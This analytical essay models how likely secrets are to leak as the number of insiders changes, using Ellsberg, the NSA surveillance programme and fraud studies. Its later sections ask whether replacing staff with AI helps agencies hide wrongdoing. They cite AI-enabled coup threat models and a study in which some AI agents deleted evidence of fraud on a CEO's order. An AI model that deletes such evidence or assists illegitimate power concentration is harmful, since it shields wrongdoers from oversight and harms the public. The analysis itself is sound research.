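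Whether people disclose independently or follow one another has a large effect on how long a secret is likely to last. If a thousand people know a secret and an average of two a year disclose it, each deciding independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them talks within a year. If only one in ten of those who talk starts a disclosure and the other nine follow, the chance is 18%, even though the average per-person rate is still 0.2% a year. When disclosures come in clusters, a secret is safer than the average rate suggests until the first person talks, and much less safe afterwards.

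### Secrets known to thousands

Ellsberg, who worked for the Defense Department and then the RAND Corporation, writes in his memoir that the overwhelming majority of secrets never leak to the public, contrary to the common belief that Washington cannot keep them. He says the executive branch can keep even very important secrets for decades, although thousands of insiders know them. Daily Kos' *The Cult of Secrecy in Government and the Undermining of Democracy* quotes the passage.

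His main example is the planning in 1964 for a larger war in Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for re-election on the promise that he sought no wider war, while his subordinates expected him to start one soon after the vote. Ellsberg estimates that at least hundreds of people in the government knew this, and probably thousands, and he dealt with about a hundred of them himself. The secret only needed to last until the election, and it did. Documents recording the planning reached the public only in 1971, when Ellsberg gave them to the press.

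Even Ellsberg tried other routes first. He spent a year and a half giving the papers to antiwar lawmakers, who all declined to speak out, according to Bunk History's page on his memoir *Secrets* (2003).

Ellsberg's claim deserves some weight because an insider sees the secrets that never come out as well as those that do. However, he doesn't list these secrets or say how many people knew each one. He also wants more people to leak, so he has a reason to emphasize how rarely they do. In his essay on whistleblowing, he writes that "No one tells," but he also praises Tamm for revealing the NSA's wiretaps, which are among his examples of long silence.

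He accepts that a secret becomes harder to keep for a given time as more people know it. But that would be true with an exponent of 0 or 0.5, so it doesn't show whether each person becomes less willing to speak.

If he is right about the level, the per-person rate must be very low. A secret known to 2,000 people who act independently has an even chance of lasting 20 years if each has about a 0.0017% chance of exposing it in a year. That is roughly a tenth of the rate at which people seem to have begun disclosures about the surveillance programme.

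Many of those thousands may not have thought they knew of any wrongdoing. Ellsberg estimates elsewhere that dozens or perhaps hundreds of officials recognized that the government was lying its way into a disastrous war, in Vietnam or later in Iraq. If 2,000 people know of a plan but only 100 see anything wrong with it, the disclosure rate among those 100 is 20 times the rate among all 2,000. The inspector general's count has the same weakness, because General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, always believed the surveillance was legal, and no doubt many of the staff he cleared did too.

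Ellsberg attributes people's silence less to fear of prison than to fear of losing their place in a group. After his trial ended in 1973, almost none of his former colleagues would be seen in a room with him for at least 15 years. Contact with him could have endangered their security clearances. If he is right, what someone risks by disclosing a secret depends on how many colleagues would shun her, and most of them may never have heard of the secret. An official who is the only person in a large agency to know of a crime could therefore find it as hard to speak up as one who shares the knowledge with hundreds. Ellsberg does not suggest that insiders were waiting for one another to act, although people may do this without noticing.

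### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers many more cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at American companies with over $750 million in assets. The cases come from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, excluding those that looked frivolous. Dyck, Morse and Zingales searched about 800 news articles per case to find who had set the exposure in motion. At Enron, for example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

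Employees brought 17% of the frauds to light, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7%. The employee figure may be too low, because insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others whom Dyck and colleagues credited.

Rewards seem to make employees considerably more likely to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the American government can claim 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries. Without a reward, employees have little to gain, and 82% of those who were named alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The study doesn't relate exposure to the number of employees who knew, so it can't show whether rewards stop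 employees from leaving disclosure to one another, as Choo and colleagues' experiment suggested they might.

The study shows why a fraud's age at exposure is a poor measure of what insiders do. If employees make 17% of exposures, doubling the rate at which they disclose would raise the overall rate of exposure by only 17%. A researcher comparing frauds that few people knew about with frauds that many knew about could easily miss such a change, or attribute to insiders a change that outsiders caused.

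Price-fixing cartels, coups and terrorist plots are hard to interpret for the same reason. A plot with more members has more people who might betray it, but also more meetings, phone calls and purchases that the police might notice. So even if large plots fail sooner, each member could be less likely to talk than a member of a small plot. A useful comparison would have to separate betrayals from discoveries by outsiders and relate each to the number of people involved. For cartels, it would have to count people as well as firms, since one executive may know about the price-fixing at one company while thirty know at another.

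Even a list of members can undercount the people who know the secret. Hagen quotes an argument by Dai and Handley-Schachler that conspiracy makes accounting fraud easier to detect, because a conspirator or somebody invited to join may report it. If the organizers of a fraud approach 40 people and recruit 20, 20 people outside the conspiracy also know about it. Those who refused probably have the least to hide and the most reason to talk. A larger conspiracy has usually approached more people. Dividing the number of betrayals by the number of members would therefore overstate the rate per person who knows, but it would distort the exponent only if the share who refused changed with the size of the conspiracy.

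### The secrets and headcounts that are missing

All these cases have the same bias as Grimes's three, since the best-kept secrets, especially those of small groups, never enter the record.

Large releases of documents partly solve this problem. The Pentagon Papers covered 23 years of decisions, and a single disclosure revealed secrets that other insiders had kept separately. Ellsberg says that the government had never declassified any of the material, some of which was over 20 years old. A historian could check which of those secrets had already reached the press. The resulting sample would include both kept and leaked secrets, although the study's compilers chose what went into the study.

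Finding out how many people knew each secret would be harder. Organizations rarely have a reason to record who has learned of their wrongdoing, and people who took no part have good reason not to mention that they knew. Ellsberg could only put the number in 1964 between hundreds and many thousands. That range alone makes the per-person rate of disclosure uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

The NSA's clearance list is a rare exception, but it has gaps too. The inspector general's draft gives no total for December 2005, when the secret came out. The list also includes people who knew only that a programme existed, and leaves out Klein, who had no clearance but worked beside the locked room.

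## Whether a few remaining insiders would leak more than a large staff

Suppose a thousand staff know their agency is copying phone records. The agency then hands the programme to AI systems and keeps only ten of the staff. Each of the ten may feel more responsible for what happens. But the agency has removed 99% of the staff who could have leaked the secret, so the secret would still be much safer even if each of the ten became moderately more willing to disclose it.

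### The argument that automation protects secrets

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson explained that a leader who wants to remove the limits on his power currently needs many people to carry out his orders. They have ethical standards, so he has to offer them a justification they can accept. AI systems could do the same work "with far fewer qualms".

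*Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, makes a similar argument using the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders with an AI workforce would not have to persuade so many people that the work was acceptable. But the figure overstates how many people could have leaked the secret, because most of those workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Replacing workers like them with AI would remove people who might refuse an order, but hardly any who could expose the secret.

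*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that came out only because conscientious officials spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. It argues that government AI systems will keep secrets unless they are designed to disclose them, so officials may give them the most controversial work. If so, agencies will tend to automate the programmes that most need a whistleblower.

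This is still mostly a prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) reports that the government's April inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, but that count doesn't show how many people the systems replaced.

The law professor Ashley Deeks also suggests that AI will make leaks a weaker check on the executive. She makes this point in *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box*. Yet in Just Security she includes whistleblowers among the checks the country will have to rely on heavily. Both may be true, in which case the country would be relying heavily on a check that AI had weakened.

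The NSA planned a cut of this kind in 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced that automation would let the agency eliminate about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, a group that had included Snowden. The aim was to reduce the number of people with access to secrets, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013) adds that the agency had started automating before the leaks and made the work a higher priority afterward.

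In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, but he didn't believe the NSA could do it. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) wrote that an agency with that much computing power would need thousands of administrators, and that some of them would be whistleblowers. He doubted that an administrator's job could be automated, but that objection carries much less weight now.

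Nobody can use the episode to test whether fewer insiders leak less. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler on a later audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found that the NSA had no solid record of how many people had such access when the leaks began. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had.

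### How much willingness would have to rise

Suppose each of the thousand people at the phone records agency independently has a 0.1% chance of disclosing the programme in a year. The chance that at least one of them discloses it that year is 63%. The table shows the equivalent chance when only ten people remain, for several values of the group-size exponent a.

| a | Chance that a given one of the ten discloses | Chance that anyone does |
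|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.63% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 33% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 94% |

For the total chance of disclosure to return to 63%, each of the ten would need a 9.5% chance of disclosing, about 95 times the old rate, which requires an exponent of almost exactly 1. The bystander experiments gave rough exponents of 0.4 for people who were apart and 0.8 for people in one room, and at either value the secret is safer after the cut.

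If the agency made a smaller cut and kept a hundred people, as in Alexander's plan, a tenfold rise in each person's likelihood of leaking would be enough to offset it. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance of exposure would fall from 63% to 27%.

Part of the public's loss is the delay. With an exponent of 0.5, ten people take ten years to reach the 63% chance of a leak that a thousand people reached in one. The programme would probably come out eventually, but the agency might have copied another nine years of records by then.

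### Why each of the ten might speak more readily

An official with 999 colleagues who know the secret has a reasonable excuse for waiting. At the rates above, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will disclose the programme within the year, and only a 37% chance that it will stay secret unless she discloses it. If she had nine such colleagues, each at the old rate, the chance that disclosure would depend on her would be 99%.

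That is a big change, but less than a threefold one. In the version of the volunteer's dilemma where each person knows only what she herself would lose by speaking, and those losses vary widely, willingness to speak rises in proportion to the chance of being pivotal. Each of the ten would have about a 0.27% chance of disclosing, and the chance that at least one did would be 2.6%. In Diekmann's original game, each would have a 10.5% chance of disclosing, and the chance that at least one did would be 67%, slightly higher than before the cut.

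Both games fit the same 63% chance of a leak among a thousand people, but their predictions for ten people differ by a factor of 25. In Diekmann's game, the thousand stay silent only because they rely on one another to speak, so they lose that reason when their colleagues are gone. In the other game, most people would stay silent even if nobody else knew, because they have too much to lose. Real secrets are much more like the second game. Officials who stay silent mainly out of fear will still be afraid after the agency has replaced their colleagues.

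People may also respond to a feeling of responsibility, apart from such calculations. Choo and colleagues' players and Brink and colleagues' managers were both less willing to disclose wrongdoing when others shared the knowledge, at least under some conditions. But those experiments compared sharing the knowledge with having it alone, so they don't show whether one of ten insiders would act differently from one of a thousand. Among Hillenbrand and colleagues' online workers, willingness fell as the number of people rose from one to three, then stayed level up to 300. If secrets work the same way, cutting the number of insiders from a thousand to ten would not change how each of them behaves, but cutting it to one or two would.

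In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson pointed out that one person with control of an AI system might need no accomplices. If staff were cut that far, only the wrongdoer would know the secret, and no one else could leak it.

A better reason to expect a rise is that each remaining insider may see more. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the seriousness of an allegation among the influences on whistleblowing, and people can judge seriousness only if they see enough of a programme to recognize what it does. Suppose that only 100 of the thousand realize that the copying is illegal, and each of them has a 1% chance of disclosing it. The average across the thousand is then 0.1%. If the ten who remain all see the whole programme and realize that it is illegal, the average rises tenfold without anyone becoming braver, and the total chance of a disclosure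 is 9.6%.

The evidence on this is indirect. In the Australian survey, 21% of the silent officials who had no duty to report said they had too little evidence. If all of them had reported, the reporting rate would have risen from about 33% to 47%. That is a useful gain but far less than tenfold, although the survey left out people who never recognized the wrongdoing.

But AI could also leave insiders seeing less. Deeks argues that lawyers will struggle to trace what data an agency's algorithms use or to tell whether it was obtained unlawfully. She quotes the staff of a congressional commission who interviewed numerous officials, many of whom freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. An official who reads an AI system's weekly summary may know less about the phone records than the clerk who used to copy them.

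### Whether anyone willing to speak is left

So far each of the ten has had the same chance of speaking. In practice, some people are more willing to speak than others, and this variation matters much more in a small group. Suppose only 1% of people would ever disclose a secret like this one, and each of them has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. The average chance per person is still 0.1% a year.

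A thousand people drawn at random from this population almost always include somebody willing to speak, but a group of ten does only about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the secret is safe as long as only those ten know it. The table compares ten people drawn this way with ten who each have the same 0.1% chance of speaking every year.

| Years | Exposed if all ten are alike | Exposed if 1% of people are willing |
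|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% |

In the first year, the chance of exposure looks the same whether everyone is equally likely to speak or only a few people ever would. Over longer periods, it keeps growing in the first case but levels off just below 10% in the second.

The same ceiling limits how much being pivotal can raise the rate of disclosure. Even if every willing person in a group of ten became certain to speak at once, the average rate per person could rise only from 0.1% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the ten speaks could rise only to 9.6%. The exponent between a thousand people and ten could therefore not exceed 0.5. A hundredfold rise in the average rate would require some of the other 99% to become willing.

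The share of people willing to disclose therefore matters more than how each of them reacts to group size. A group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one willing person if 10% of the population is willing, but only a 1% chance if 0.1% is. Games with small sums of money suggest a large share, since about 70% of bystanders in Campos-Mercade's Copenhagen experiment were prepared to help. The NSA's warrantless surveillance suggests a very small one, since perhaps one in a few hundred of those who knew talked to the New York Times in four years, though others might have spoken later.

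A person's willingness to leak can change, however. Ellsberg worked on the Vietnam War for years before he turned against it, and anyone assessing him in 1964 would probably have put him among the 99%. If ordinary officials can change like this, the ceiling is not absolute. But a staff of a thousand also has a hundred times as many people who might change as a group of ten.

### Whom the agency keeps

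Treating the remaining insiders as a random draw from the staff overstates the chance of a leak, because an agency that is breaking the law has every reason to keep the people it trusts. If its managers remove nine in ten of the people who would speak, the chance that the ten remaining insiders include at least one falls from 9.6% to 1.0%. That would cancel a tenfold rise in willingness from any other cause.

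There is good evidence that leaders try to select for loyalty. Davidson describes how heads of state who dismantle democratic checks fill courts and legislatures with their supporters. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) is an interview study about AI copies of managers. Both managers and workers in the study expected employers to bring in more compliant people to replace those who refused to work with the copies. These were guesses about ordinary offices, so they are weak evidence about secret programmes.

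Leaders may not be able to tell who will leak. Ellsberg and Snowden both passed the government's checks. A small group allows much closer vetting. Schneier puts the cost of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000, so for what it spends on clearing a thousand people, the agency could spend $400,000 on each of ten. Nobody seems to have measured how well such scrutiny predicts disclosure. The agency also may not be able to choose staff by loyalty alone, since it has to keep people who understand the AI systems.

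The people who remain are also more likely to have taken part. A large programme has clerks and technicians who know what is going on but made none of the decisions. AI systems can take over their work, leaving the officials who gave the orders. In Davidson's account, plotters commit one another to the plot by starting with small steps and moving on to worse ones. At an AI company, for example, a few people might begin by not reporting a new capability, and then write their AI system's rules so that it obeys only them.

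He also discusses Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. The case shows that ordinary employees can go along with something plainly illegal, but it's weak evidence about small groups because many engineers and managers had to be involved. Shared guilt can keep people silent in a large group as well as in a small one.

Interviewing Davidson for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that plotters could agree to let an AI system watch their messages for signs of betrayal, and Davidson added that AI might make lie detection possible. Neither idea is based on evidence from real groups. If such monitoring works, it would also be cheap enough for an agency to use on a thousand people, so it would lower everyone's chance of speaking without necessarily changing the exponent. Friendship may matter more in a small group, since close ties made people less willing to report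 a fellow member in experiments by Batolas and colleagues. Deeks thinks groupthink may also develop among the very few national security officials who can judge whether AI systems are any good.

Small groups offer much less anonymity than large ones. Suppose investigators can thoroughly examine 20 people after a leak. If they choose at random among a thousand suspects, they have a 2% chance of examining the leaker. With ten suspects, they can examine everyone. This arithmetic doesn't show how people react, and only Robinson and colleagues' experiment bears directly on that. In it, people were more willing to report when others also knew, but Brink and colleagues' result conflicts with this.

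O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an anonymous, untraceable way to reach inspectors general or Congress. That would help someone in a large agency more than it would help one of ten remaining insiders, because even an untraceable message can contain a detail that only three people knew. In a group of ten, the only people who would speak may be those willing to be named, and anonymity makes no difference to them.

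Corroboration also becomes harder when fewer people know. If a newspaper wants a second source, and each of the other people who know has a 1% chance of agreeing to confirm the story, at least one of 999 colleagues would almost certainly agree. With nine colleagues, the chance is under 9%. Real cases strongly support the need for corroboration. For example, insiders approached the Electronic Frontier Foundation before Klein did, but offered nothing a court could use. Agreements to speak only if enough others do would also help little, since a group of ten may never contain enough people to reach the threshold.

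Documents can replace a second witness, and someone who supervises an entire AI system may be able to copy all of its records. But the system may also be able to destroy those records. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated company whose chief executive told them to delete messages that contained evidence of fraud and violence. Some refused, but others deleted the messages, in some cases after reasoning explicitly about the crimes they were covering up. A whistleblower whose agency used agents like these might find her proof deleted.

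### Where the other 990 people went

Dismissing staff does not reduce the number of people who know the secret. If 990 people leave the phone records agency and each keeps a 0.1% yearly chance of disclosing, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in the next year is still 63%. Grimes assumed that the last members of a shrinking group would panic and talk, but he was describing a group that shrinks because its members die.

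Former staff might be more willing to speak, because some will be angry and the agency can no longer fire them, just as AT&T could not fire Klein. But they have lost access to documents, and many will need a security clearance for their next job. Their knowledge also goes out of date. If the rate at which they disclose halves every two years, the chance that at least one of them exposes the programme is 57% in the first year, 14% in the sixth and under 3% in the eleventh. Over their lifetimes, the chance is 94%.

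Automation therefore protects secrets that begin after the staff have left, but does little to protect older ones. If an agency automated before it started copying phone records, only ten people would know about the copying from the start. The suggestion that officials will give new and controversial work to AI systems describes this case.

A group that was always small is also the easiest to compare with the laboratory experiments, in which researchers fixed the group's size at the start. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, while the founders of a secret programme choose whom to tell. Nobody outside such a programme's small group knows the secret, except perhaps people who turned down an invitation to join.

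If staff were cut at random, the laboratory exponents would apply once the former staff no longer mattered. A real agency wouldn't choose at random, but if it dismissed people according to which jobs AI could do, the remaining staff might be about as loyal as the original staff, though their professional duties would differ. Deeks expects AI to shift power from agency lawyers to engineers. If the lawyers and auditors leave while the engineers stay, the agency loses the people whose jobs most clearly oblige them to object.

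If the agency keeps only its most loyal people, estimates of leaking based on the laboratory exponents will be too high for the ten who remain. But the former staff now include nearly everyone who was ever willing to speak, and being dismissed has given them a grievance. The purge could therefore protect a new secret, which the former staff would never learn, while making an existing one more likely to leak.

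No data exist to test any of this on a real automated agency. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, and few empirical studies of whistleblowing in general.

### Others who might find out

The count of ten may also be too low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the people who could blow the whistle on a large hidden AI project. Besides the researchers and the officials who ordered it, they include maintenance and security staff at the data centre, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments. Many of them would know that the project existed without knowing what it was for, though Klein learned a good deal about the NSA's surveillance in a job of that kind. An agency that used computers it already had would need fewer of these people.

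The AI systems themselves might refuse or disclose. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) relays an argument that organizations that digitalize their work should preserve the ability to disobey, possibly for humans as well as machines. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, which tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A refusal would not expose anything, but it might force the agency to return that part of the work to human staff, which would increase the number of people who know.

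O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could alert Congress automatically in appropriate cases. Even if it could, a thousand copies of one model would be a poor substitute for a thousand people. Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, remarked that a coup would probably be harder to start with AI systems as diverse as people are. Copies of one model are much less diverse. If a model has a 5% chance of reporting the phone records programme and all its copies decide alike, the chance that any copy reports it is still 5%. If a thousand people each had a 5% chance and decided independently, at least one would almost certainly report it.
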